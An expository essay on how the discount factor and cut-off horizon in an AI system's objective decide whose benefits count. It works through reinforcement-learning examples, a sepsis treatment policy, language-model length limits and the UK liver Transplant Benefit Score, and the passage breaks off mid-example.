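# How the time horizon in an AI system's objective decides whose interests it serves

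## What a time horizon is and how it chooses between people

An AI system that learns from rewards or ranks options by a score has an objective, which is the quantity its designers have set it to maximise. For a warehouse robot the objective might be parcels moved, and for a hospital's allocation rule it might be years of life gained. Every such objective has a time horizon, the period over which the quantity is counted, even when nobody has written one down. A robot that maximises the parcels it moves this hour may wear out its motors and move far fewer over the year.

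The horizon affects people unequally because benefits arrive at different times. One patient gains from a treatment within weeks, another over decades. If the objective stops counting benefits early, or counts late ones at a fraction of their size, it undercounts the second patient's gain, however large it is. Economists have used a formula that gives later benefits less weight since Paul Samuelson's work of 1937. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, uses the same formula, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) recount in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*.

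### Rewards, returns and weights

A reward is a number that the system receives at one step of time. Write r₀ for the reward at the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The return is the sum of these rewards, and in the simplest case the sum stops at some step T:

G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

T is the cut-off horizon. Whatever happens after it does not enter the objective. Some tasks supply their own T, since a game of chess ends, but a power station or a health service runs on indefinitely, and then the plain sum breaks down. A plan that earns 1 per step for ever and a plan that earns 2 per step for ever both total infinity, so the objective cannot rank them. The usual repair is to shrink each reward according to its delay:

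G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds R, the infinite sum of discounted rewards cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). If γ = 0, only the present step's reward counts. A system is myopic if its objective, like this one, ignores or heavily discounts what comes after the near term.

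Economists more often quote a discount rate r per year, where γ = 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.952. Some textbooks call γ itself a discount rate, which can cause mistakes because a high γ means patience and a high r means impatience. How patient a given γ is also depends on the length of a step. A factor of 0.99 per year is patient, but 0.99 per day gives a benefit one year away 2.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, equivalent to an annual discount rate of roughly 3,800 per cent.

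The effective horizon measures how far ahead discounted rewards still carry much weight. It is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), which applies the same arithmetic to remembered events, explains that discounting at 0.99 gives the same total weight as counting about 100 steps equally. The half-life, ln(½)/ln(γ), is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, about 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

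Neither number is a hard cut-off. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold 63 per cent of the total weight, and later steps hold the other 37 per cent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1 per cent, γ = 0.99 gives 459 steps. The same work treats a cut-off as a kind of discounting. It defines a discount function as any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum, which includes lists whose weights drop to zero after a given step.

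So a designer who picks γ also picks a horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls it "an illusion" that discounting avoids an arbitrary end date, because γ fixes an effective horizon, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared measurement that is also called a time horizon but means something different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50 per cent. The hours describe the task's difficulty, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.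 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version still grades tasks by human completion time but adds far longer ones. This task-length horizon measures an agent's ability and doesn't limit what an objective counts. A company could train a model capable of two-day tasks using only the user's rating of its next reply, and a health service could score a simple formula on outcomes thirty years away.

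### Ann and Ben

Suppose a system can give Ann 10 units of benefit at step 1, or Ben 15 units at step 20, but cannot do both. The units are comparable and both benefits are certain. The weighted values then depend on γ alone:

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Ann's 10 units | Ben's 15 units | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 1.8 | Ann |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 5.4 | Ann |
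| 0.97 | 33 | 22.8 | 9.7 | 8.2 | Ann |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 9.9 | 12.3 | Ben |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 9.99 | 14.7 | Ben |

Ben waits 19 steps longer than Ann, so he wins when 15 × γ¹⁹ is greater than 10, which happens when γ is above (10/15)^(1/19), or about 0.979. A designer who raised γ from 0.97 to 0.98 to make training run more smoothly, quite possibly without knowing that Ann or Ben existed, would have moved the benefit from Ann to Ben even though nothing about either of them had changed.

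The choice between two people depends on how much later one benefit arrives and on the ratio of the two benefits. Falling within the effective horizon is not enough for a person to be chosen. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps and Ben's benefit arrives at step 20, on the edge of it, yet he loses by a wide margin. The γ at which he draws level has an effective horizon of about 47 steps.

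A cut-off ignores any benefit that arrives after it, however large. If the objective stops at step 10, Ben's 15 units count for nothing, and so would 15,000. With discounting, he could still win if his benefit were large enough, which means about 26.5 units at γ = 0.95 or 12.1 at γ = 0.99. If the cut-off is at step 20 or later, with no discounting before it, Ben's full 15 units count and he wins easily, so a one-step difference in timing can decide whether a benefit counts fully or not at all.

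The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a single action instead gives Ann 10 units at step 1 and makes Ben lose 15 units at step 20, its return at γ = 0.95 is about +4.1, so the system takes it. At γ = 0.99 the return is about −2.4, so the system does not take it.

A high γ is not necessarily kinder. At γ = 0.999, the system would help Ben instead of Ann even if he gained only 10.2 units, so Ann would go without so that Ben could get a 2 per cent larger benefit 19 steps later. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the units are and whether Ann can wait.

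### Who stands on each side

The same formula covers morally very different situations. In the mildest, Ann and Ben are the same person. The system can give Ann 10 units soon or 15 units later, and she takes both the loss and the gain, so we can judge the choice by her own preference. A system with a γ of 0.95 serves her badly if she would rather wait, and one with a γ of 0.99 serves her just as badly if she needs the 10 units now. She can also complain afterwards and have the setting changed.

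That standard no longer applies with two living people. Neither Ann's impatience nor Ben's patience justifies giving one of them less so that the other can have more. Once a designer adds both people's rewards into one return, γ becomes the rate of exchange between their rewards, even if the designer chose it for an unrelated purpose. Both people can at least object. They can also test how much of the result the horizon explains by holding the size and certainty of each benefit fixed, changing only γ or the cut-off, and seeing whether the winner changes. It does when Ann stands to gain 10 units and Ben 15. If Ben had stood to gain only 8, he would have lost at every γ from 0 to 1, and blaming the horizon would be a mistake.

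People not yet born are in the weakest position. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit to someone a century from now has to be about 19 times as large as a benefit today to count equally. Card and Smith (2020) argue in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that deciding what to value is a political act, and that because the unborn have no voice in it, present decision-makers bear more responsibility towards future generations.

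A long horizon can fail people alive now just as badly. A system might manage a fund that grows by one unit per step and that it can pay out only once, to whoever is alive at the time. A payout at step t gives a return of γᵗ × t, which is highest around step 20 when γ = 0.95 and around step 100 when γ = 0.99. With no discounting and no cut-off, waiting one more step always raises the return, so the system never pays anyone.

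The length of the horizon is also a separate question from whom the objective includes, though the two are easy to confuse. Card and Smith examined common statistical tests of fairness for decisions such as bank loans, such as requiring that equal shares of older and younger applicants get one. The tests based on outcomes cover only the immediate consequences of each decision, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. At the moment of approval, a loan that pays for an education looks the same as one that ends in ruin. These tests also leave out everyone except the applicants. Extending the horizon by twenty years would include what later happened to the borrower, but not what happened to the borrower's neighbours and children unless somebody added them.

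### Why designers set a horizon

Most of the reasons for having a horizon do not depend on any view about how much the future is worth. The simplest is that the sum of rewards has to converge. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's willingness to trade the present for the future, while reinforcement-learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter, chosen because it keeps returns finite and helps the calculation settle on an answer. That is a good mathematical reason to set γ below 1. It is not a reason to prefer 0.95 over 0.999, because the sum converges at both, even though the system would serve different people under each.

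Uncertainty is a better reason to discount, because it can justify a particular value of γ. If there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that the whole process ends, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.99ᵗ, and γ = 0.99 accounts for that risk. Fedus and colleagues interpret γ this way, as the probability of continuing from one step to the next. On this interpretation, a choice of γ is a claim about the world that can be checked. A designer who defends γ = 0.95 on these grounds must accept that Ben has a 64 per cent chance of never receiving his benefit. The defence fails if his 15 units were certain, as the example assumed.

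Card and Smith call discounting hard to avoid in practice because of a looser kind of uncertainty. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with distance, and long-range prediction fails in chaotic systems even for someone who knows all the causes. This seems a good reason for modest confidence about distant effects, but a weaker one for applying a single γ to everything, because some distant effects are easy to foresee (a pension falls due on a known date) and some near ones are not. Discounting for the chance that Ben's benefit never comes also counts that chance twice if the forecast already allows for it.

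Longer horizons are also harder to learn with, because delayed outcomes are slow to collect and more of them have to be estimated. An estimate of return at γ = 0.999 has to be roughly right about a thousand steps of consequences, compared with about twenty at γ = 0.95. With scarce data, the shorter horizon can give better decisions even for people who care about the longer one. *Past-Discounting is Key* reports a related experiment in which the discount applies to the past. A program learned to hand out two resources per step among ten recipients, two of whom always had high needs, and most of its reward came from keeping the accumulated shares fair. When it tracked everyone's full undiscounted history, it did well in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a version with no memory, because the running totals had grown too large to learn from. Versions that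 gradually discounted old allocations kept learning at every length, and a factor of 0.99 worked well under both of the fairness measures tried. The result shows a limit of one learning method with a fixed budget of a million training steps, not that old allocations stop mattering to the people who missed out, and a better learner might handle the full record.

The remaining reason is preference. The designer, or the people served, may actually want sooner benefits to count for more. This is just a fact about a person when she chooses for herself, but it becomes a value judgment when applied across people, and it is the only reason given here that is a value judgment from the start. In its purest form, pure time preference, a benefit gets less weight only because it comes later, apart from any risk or growth in wealth. Card and Smith see no obvious good reason for this where moral value is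 concerned. They list the discount factor as something reasonable people may dispute, alongside the value and probability of outcomes. If γ mixes risk, convenience and impatience, nobody can defend or attack it on clear grounds. Setting a horizon shorter than the technical reasons require is also a value judgment, because it means deciding that the people beyond the horizon can bear the difference.

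### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Everything so far has used exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same γ, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Fedus and colleagues cite extensive evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

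Their example is a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people take the million. Offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. An exponential discounter can't make both choices, because both depend on whether the daily discount factor γ is above or below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. A hyperbolic discounter can, but his preferences are time-inconsistent. On day 365 he will want to take the million instead of waiting as he planned on day 0, though he has learned nothing new.

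Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that when discount weights depend on the delay from the present moment, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. A cut-off that always lies ten steps ahead causes preference reversals as time passes, while one fixed to a calendar date does not. Suppose Ann would receive 10 units at step 10 and Ben 15 at step 12. Under the ten-step cut-off, the system favours Ann at step 0, when only her benefit counts, but favours Ben by step 2, when both count and his is larger.

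Hyperbolic discounting need not be an error, because it can follow from uncertainty about risk. Peter Sozou derived this result in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues reproduce the argument. Suppose a promised reward faces a constant hazard λ, so that it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If λ is known, this is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If λ is unknown, and beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging the survival probability over every possible λ gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic curve. A promise that has survived a year was probably safe all along, so one more day adds little risk. But the argument doesn't justify preference reversals. Someone who lowered their estimate of λ as the promise survived would keep to their original plan. The reversals come from applying the same steep curve afresh at every step, ignoring how long the promise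 has already survived.

When a system serves several people, a reversal of this kind changes whom it serves. Suppose k = 0.1, Ann's 10 units fall due at step 101, and Ben's 15 fall due at step 120. At step 0, Ann's benefit is worth 0.90 and Ben's 1.15, so the system plans to serve Ben. The two values are equal at step 73. From step 74 Ann's is higher, and the system will switch to her unless something binds it to its first plan. Ben may have spent those 73 steps relying on that plan. With an exponential objective, the system would have kept the choice it made at step 0, because the ratio of Ben's discounted benefit to Ann's stays at 1.5 × γ¹⁹ however far off both benefits are.

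## The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Designers often discount for practical reasons. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of methods, adopts discounting "for mathematical convenience" and to match common practice. If one designer sets γ to 0.99 because a benefit really is worth 1 per cent less to its recipient for each step of delay, and another does so because training failed at 0.999, their systems will treat Ann and Ben in exactly the same way.

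### What the axioms settle

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axiomatic derivation of discounting in 1960. He listed conditions that a person's preferences over streams of outcomes might meet, then worked out which formulas meet them. One condition is stationarity. If two streams begin with the same outcome, deleting that outcome and moving everything else one step earlier must not change which stream the person prefers. Another is impatience, which means that someone who will get a good outcome and a bad one would rather have the good one first. If the value of one step's outcome also doesn't depend on its neighbours, the resulting formula is a sum of the outcomes' values, with the value at step t weighted by γᵗ and γ below 1.

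Stationarity makes γ constant, but neither condition determines its value. A person can satisfy both with a γ of 0.5 or 0.999. A designer therefore can't use Koopmans's result to decide whether to help Ann or Ben. The result also describes one person's preferences, not those of several principals with different discount factors.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether rationality requires even a constant γ once an agent acts under uncertainty. The objects of preference are "prospects", each made up of a starting state and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from there on. Pitis imposes seven axioms:

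- Asymmetry: nobody prefers p to q and also q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if p is no better than q, and q no better than r, then p is no better than r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same chance of r leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if p beats q and q beats r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
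- Dynamic consistency: the ranking of future plans just before an action matches the ranking just after it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another approaches the value of following it for ever.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they give every prospect a number. Dynamic consistency then does most of the work. The numbers before an action and the expected numbers after it must rank plans identically, and two such scales can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. So the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

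U = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U from the next state)

The multiplier Γ replaces γ and can differ for each state and action. It can exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the future is still discounted in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out by imagining an agent that repeats an action with a multiplier above 1 forever, so that its utility grows without limit. Pitis replies that preferences needn't cover impossible sequences, such as a chess player making the same pawn move on every turn.

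Pitis illustrates what a constant γ misses with a walker on a cliff that has three parallel paths. The walker can jump down a level but never climb. Walking forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50, and Pitis assigns values to four routes that mix the paths. The values satisfy all seven axioms, but no constant γ below 1 reproduces them in a model with three states. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other five routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the low one.

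For any constant γ below 1, there is nonetheless a set of rewards under which the best policy stays best and keeps its true value. A designer can therefore build patience into the rewards instead of γ. Suppose γ has to be 0.95, but Ann and Ben should be treated as they would be at 0.99. The designer can achieve this by recording Ann's benefit as 10.4 units and Ben's as 34.2, and the system then favours Ben. An auditor therefore can't tell whom a system favours from γ alone and has to read the rewards too. However, the designer must already know the true utilities to work out the rewards, and the guarantee covers only the best policy. Pitis shows that worse policies can still be ranked in the wrong order, which matters because trained systems rarely find the best one.

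*Reward Tweaking* (2020) applies a similar idea. It learns altered rewards that lead a short-horizon planner to earn a high total of the original reward. On one simulated control task, this raised the average score at γ = 0.99 from about 3,200 to about 3,400. Without the altered rewards, the learner failed at any higher γ, even though the task was finite.

### How a lower γ helps a learner

That failure is typical of why practitioners lower γ. Many methods learn a value for each state, meaning the return they predict from that state onwards. They improve it with the Bellman update, which replaces the old value of a state s by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, for the best available action:

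V(s) ← r + γV(s′)

If the current values are wrong by at most D, after one full round of updates they are wrong by at most γD. Reducing an error to 1 per cent of its size takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. At γ = 1 the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink. Rawat notes that even the guarantee for γ below 1 applies to dynamic programming, where the rules of the environment are known. A learner that works from sampled experience has weaker guarantees.

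A higher discount factor also makes the return noisier. If every reward carries independent noise of variance 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 10 at γ = 0.95, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. The learner therefore needs far more experience to detect Ben's benefit.

Scarce data can also make a shorter horizon the better choice. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate two discount factors that usually share a symbol. The evaluation factor is part of the objective and is used to measure how good a policy is. The planning factor is a setting in the algorithm that searches for a policy. If the planner has a perfect model of the world, it gets the best results when the two factors are equal. If the model is estimated from limited data, a lower planning factor can produce a policy that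 scores better on the original, longer-horizon objective.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a method fits accidents of its data. At a planning factor of 0, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, namely the one that grabs the largest immediate reward in each state. As the factor rises, more policies could be optimal under some model of the world, and a planner with many candidates is more likely to pick one that merely looks good in a small sample. Write H* for the effective horizon of the true objective and H for that of the planner. Their bound on the value lost in any state is then

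loss ≤ R(H* − H) + 2RH²√(ln(2SAP/δ)/2n)

Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning factor, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term, the loss from short-sightedness, falls as H grows, while the second, the loss from a faulty model, grows with H². Ignoring changes in P, the bound is lowest at an H proportional to √n, so the best horizon roughly doubles when the amount of data quadruples.

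To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, all with an evaluation factor of 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of fewer than three steps against a true one of 100. These are small artificial problems where the effects of actions fade quickly, so the figure shouldn't be applied to medicine or lending. The gain from planning over a shorter horizon also depends on someone still judging the policy by the long one. Jiang and colleagues also show how to choose the planning factor by holding back part of the data and testing candidate policies on it at the evaluation factor.

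### Where the shortcut misfires

A regulariser is any technique that restrains overfitting. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor γ is equivalent to leaving it unchanged and adding a penalty term to the training. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers lower γ in this way in mobile health, medicine and education, and identifies what the practice assumes.

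Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.95. Rathnam and colleagues prove that the planner picks the same policy as one that keeps 0.99 but assumes that, at every step, there is a probability of about 4 per cent that its action has no influence on what happens next. It is strange to make this assumption uniformly, because when two treatments lead to very different futures, it makes them look more alike than they are in the data.

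The discount also regularises most where data are plentiful and least where they are scarce. The assumption amounts to adding invented observations to the data in proportion to the real ones. With these two factors, a treatment recorded 1,000 times gets the equivalent of 42 invented observations, and one recorded 10 times gets less than half of one. A sensible regulariser would do the reverse, making estimates more cautious where records are scarce. This suggests that patients with common conditions lose some well-documented late benefits to the discount, while patients with rare conditions get little protection from plans based on noise.

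Rathnam and colleagues found that a regulariser with the same strength for every state and action clearly beat lowering γ in two of three small test problems and roughly matched it in the third. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the two did about equally well, and setting either one badly mattered more than which one was used. A method that adjusted its strength to the data for each state and action came close to the best result without tuning. Lowering γ is therefore often a tolerable shortcut, but there are alternatives that do not shorten the horizon.

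Even a small change in the discount factor can matter if it determines whether the effective horizon is long enough for the task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values information. On a simulated diagnosis task, both agents were effectively myopic at γ = 0.9 and 0.95 because the horizon was too short for the series of observations the diagnosis needed. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than the reward-only agent's. On a simpler task with one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ.

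### Tasks that never end

All of this assumes that a true γ exists and that the planner departs from it for convenience. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) dispute that assumption for continuing tasks, such as running a warehouse, which don't divide into separate episodes.

To compare policies, an optimisation problem needs one number for each policy, but discounting gives each policy a separate value for every state. Suppose policy A is worth 10 from state 1 and 2 from state 2, while policy B is worth 6 from both. Neither is better in every state. This doesn't matter in a small problem, because a table can list a separate action for each state, and some policy will be best in all of them. Real systems have too many states for a table, so they use function approximation, typically a neural network, which can represent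 only some policies. The policy that is best in every state may not be among them, and then discounting alone doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

Someone has to decide how much each state counts, because choosing γ doesn't settle it. When the states are different people's circumstances, this means deciding how much each person's circumstances count. One could weight states by how often the system starts in them. Naik and colleagues object that a long-running system may never return to its starting states, so those states deserve no special weight. This objection is convincing for a warehouse but less so for a clinic, where each patient's arrival is a natural start.

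They prefer to score a policy by averaging its discounted return over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. If the system's states already follow their long-run frequencies, the expected reward is the same number r̄ at every step, so the discounted return is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). Changing γ therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking is the same as under average reward, the mean reward per step over an endless run, so γ would be purely a tuning setting.

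Common algorithms, however, choose the action that looks best from the current state at the given γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated choice between going left, which earns 1 immediately, and going right, which earns 2 after five steps. The learner goes left at γ = 0.8 and right at γ = 0.9. If both routes take equally long to return to the start, going right earns twice as much per step, but a learner at 0.8 will keep going left forever. In these algorithms, γ changes the problem being solved, regardless of what the designer intended.

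Average reward also has a serious flaw as a way to serve people, because any one-time benefit averages out to zero over an endless run. Ann's 10 units and Ben's 15 would not change the average, and neither would a thousand years of hardship before a slightly better steady state. Average reward suits flows of similar benefits, such as parcels delivered per hour, far better than single events in a life.

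Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard that avoids this. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best from every state for all γ above some critical value. In the choice between Ann and Ben, helping Ben meets the standard because that is the better choice at every γ above 0.979. Any problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and it also maximises average reward. The fund that grows by one unit per step has no such policy, since its best payout date keeps moving later as γ approaches 1.

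The critical value of γ is hard to use in practice. It depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the learner doesn't know in advance, and *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a few states can push it very high. Raising γ towards 1 makes most algorithms unstable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that the approach works best when the best action is clearly better than the next best, a gap that can collapse over long horizons. If a system earns about 1 per step at γ = 0.999, its values are near 1,000, so a 1 per cent estimation error is about 10 units and can hide a 5-unit difference between helping Ann and helping Ben.

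### True ends and time limits

A learner can also acquire a cut-off horizon by accident, through the way its software handles the end of an episode. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, a widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning, distinguish two kinds of ending. Termination means that the task reached a state where it is over, as when a robot falls. Truncation means that the task could have continued but a clock stopped it. The difference enters at the last update:

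1. The learner takes its final action in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. If the task truly ended there, no more rewards can follow, so the correct new value for s is r.
3. If a time limit stopped it, more rewards would have followed, so the correct value is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the learner's own estimate of what it missed. Using an estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.
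4. A learner that treats the time limit as a true end uses r in both cases, which gives the whole future after the limit a value of zero. Later updates pass that zero back to earlier states.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, its value is 100. If training stops every 100 steps and counts no reward after the stop, the return is 63 from the first step, 10 from ten steps before the limit and 1 from the last step. The machine looks the same at every step, so a learner that can't observe the time step averages these returns and estimates the value at about 37. A time limit at step 10 excludes Ben's interests as completely as a deliberate cut-off would, even if γ is raised to 0.999.

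Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the mistake and its remedies. In one experiment, a program moved around a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another, and each episode lasted at most three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearer goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. A learner that could see the remaining time headed for the nearer goal when it could get there and otherwise stayed put. A learner that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the more rewarding goal, which is correct if the three-step limit exists only in training.

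The results were similar for a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. When the robot was given the time remaining in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and would have fallen had the run continued. It learned to hop for at least a million steps when trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated robots that often reach the limit.

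The remedy works only if V(s′) is a reasonable estimate, so the learner needs experience of what happens after the limit. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different states, so that some begin where others were cut short. If every training record stops at one year, bootstrapping cannot recover what happens in year two.

The longer view is not always correct, either. When a deadline is real, bootstrapping past it credits the system with rewards that nobody will receive. A care system that treated a dying patient's last month as an arbitrary cut-off could accept pain for the patient now in return for a recovery that will never come. Software can treat the two kinds of ending differently. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training, uses a value of zero after a termination and a supplied continuation value after a truncation, but somebody still has to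 label each ending correctly.

### A sepsis policy and its 90 days

γ may be a poor guide to a system's real horizon. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. The system recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, each covering up to 72 hours in four-hour steps. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with γ = 0.99.

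At that γ, a reward 18 steps away, at the end of the full 72 hours, keeps 83 per cent of its weight. The result at 90 days enters as a reward at the end of the treatment record, so γ doesn't discount it over every four-hour period in the 90 days, which would have cut its weight to 0.4 per cent. The 90-day cut-off in the reward therefore set the horizon, and γ had little effect on it.

Moving the reward's cut-off to hospital discharge would have excluded about two in five of the deaths within 90 days. In the training data, 18.9 per cent of patients died within 90 days and 11.3 per cent died in hospital. The second database, on which the researchers tested the policy, had no 90-day outcomes, so they had to use hospital mortality there.

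Critics suggested rewarding short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that trials had found treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened long-term survival. That is a good argument for a horizon of 90 days over one of four hours, but not for 90 days over other long horizons. A patient who dies on day 91 counts as a full success. So does one who survives with failed kidneys or lasting confusion. The horizon explains only part of that omission, because many such injuries are present well before day 90 and the reward counts only survival. Extending the horizon to five years would capture later deaths but still omit these injuries.

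The estimated benefit of the policy is also uncertain because the researchers never used it to treat patients. They estimated its value from past patients whose doctors happened to act as it recommended, a method they acknowledge is difficult and possibly biased. They described the system as nowhere near ready for clinical use.

### Length limits in language-model training

When developers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, each token (a word or part of a word) can serve as one step, and often the only reward comes with the finished answer. At the first token, a γ of 0.99 would shrink the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer to about 0.004 per cent of its full value, so the start of the answer would get almost no credit for the result. Developers therefore commonly set γ to 1.

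The length limit is therefore the horizon that matters. Suppose training stops every answer at 8,000 tokens and gives unfinished ones a score of zero. If users will face the same limit, that score is correct, because they would receive no answer. If the deployed model may write more, the score treats a truncated answer as a failed one, and training will favour short methods over slower ones that would have worked. Leaving unfinished answers out of the update avoids that bias, but it also removes any pressure to stop rambling.

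An undiscounted objective can still be very short-sighted about people's interests. If γ = 1 and the episode ends with the reply, the first token counts as much as the last, but what happens to the user the next day has no weight. Knowing γ and where the episode ends isn't enough to tell whether the trained model itself becomes myopic.

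## The five-year limit in Britain's liver transplant score

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked adults in the UK who are waiting for a liver. When a liver becomes available, a computer predicts how long each suitable patient would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeons decline it, the offer passes to the next patient.

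Both predictions stop at five years, so nothing later counts. The score doesn't discount within that period, so a day in the fifth year counts as much as tomorrow. It also doesn't adjust for quality of life, so a day of misery counts as a full day.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in effect from that October, traces the score to a working group formed in 2013. The group had to find the scheme that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit, which combines their need for a transplant with how well they would do after it. The formula now uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor.

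The score governs only some donor livers. Emergency patients come first, and when the donor's heart had stopped before death was declared, hospitals choose among their own patients. A liver from a brain-dead donor that reaches the ordinary adult list has a one in ten chance of going to someone with a "variant syndrome", whose suffering the usual severity measures miss. These patients are ranked by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the whole UK liver list in its report for the year to March 2025.

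### Days lived or the chance of surviving

Accounts differ on which survival figures the score subtracts. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe them as each patient's likelihood of surviving five years with and without the transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper of November 2021, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, uses the phrase "five year survival", which could mean that likelihood or the time a patient can expect to live within the five years.

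The score expresses predicted survival as a length of time. An appendix to the methods paper adds the predicted survival after transplant to the time a patient has already spent waiting and totals the results as life years, which wouldn't work if the prediction were a percentage. Researchers who have calculated the score also report values above 1,000, too high for a percentage, and below 1,826, the number of days in five years.

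Write S₁(t) for the probability that a patient is alive t days from now with the transplant, and S₀(t) for the probability without it. Then

Score = [S₁(1) + S₁(2) + … + S₁(1826)] − [S₀(1) + S₀(2) + … + S₀(1826)]

Each bracket is roughly the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next five years. S₁ also falls if the new liver fails, and S₀ also falls if the patient becomes too ill to stay on the list.

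Two patients would die without a transplant, one in six months and the other in four years. If a transplant would keep both alive past five years, a score based on the chance of surviving five years would rank them equally, because neither would live that long without it. The real score gives the first patient 4.5 years of benefit and the second patient one year.

### Maya and Tom

Suppose a liver would suit two patients. Maya is young and would live 25 years with it and 3 without. Tom is older and would live 12 years with it and 1 without. The numbers are invented, and each lifespan is treated as certain to keep the arithmetic simple.

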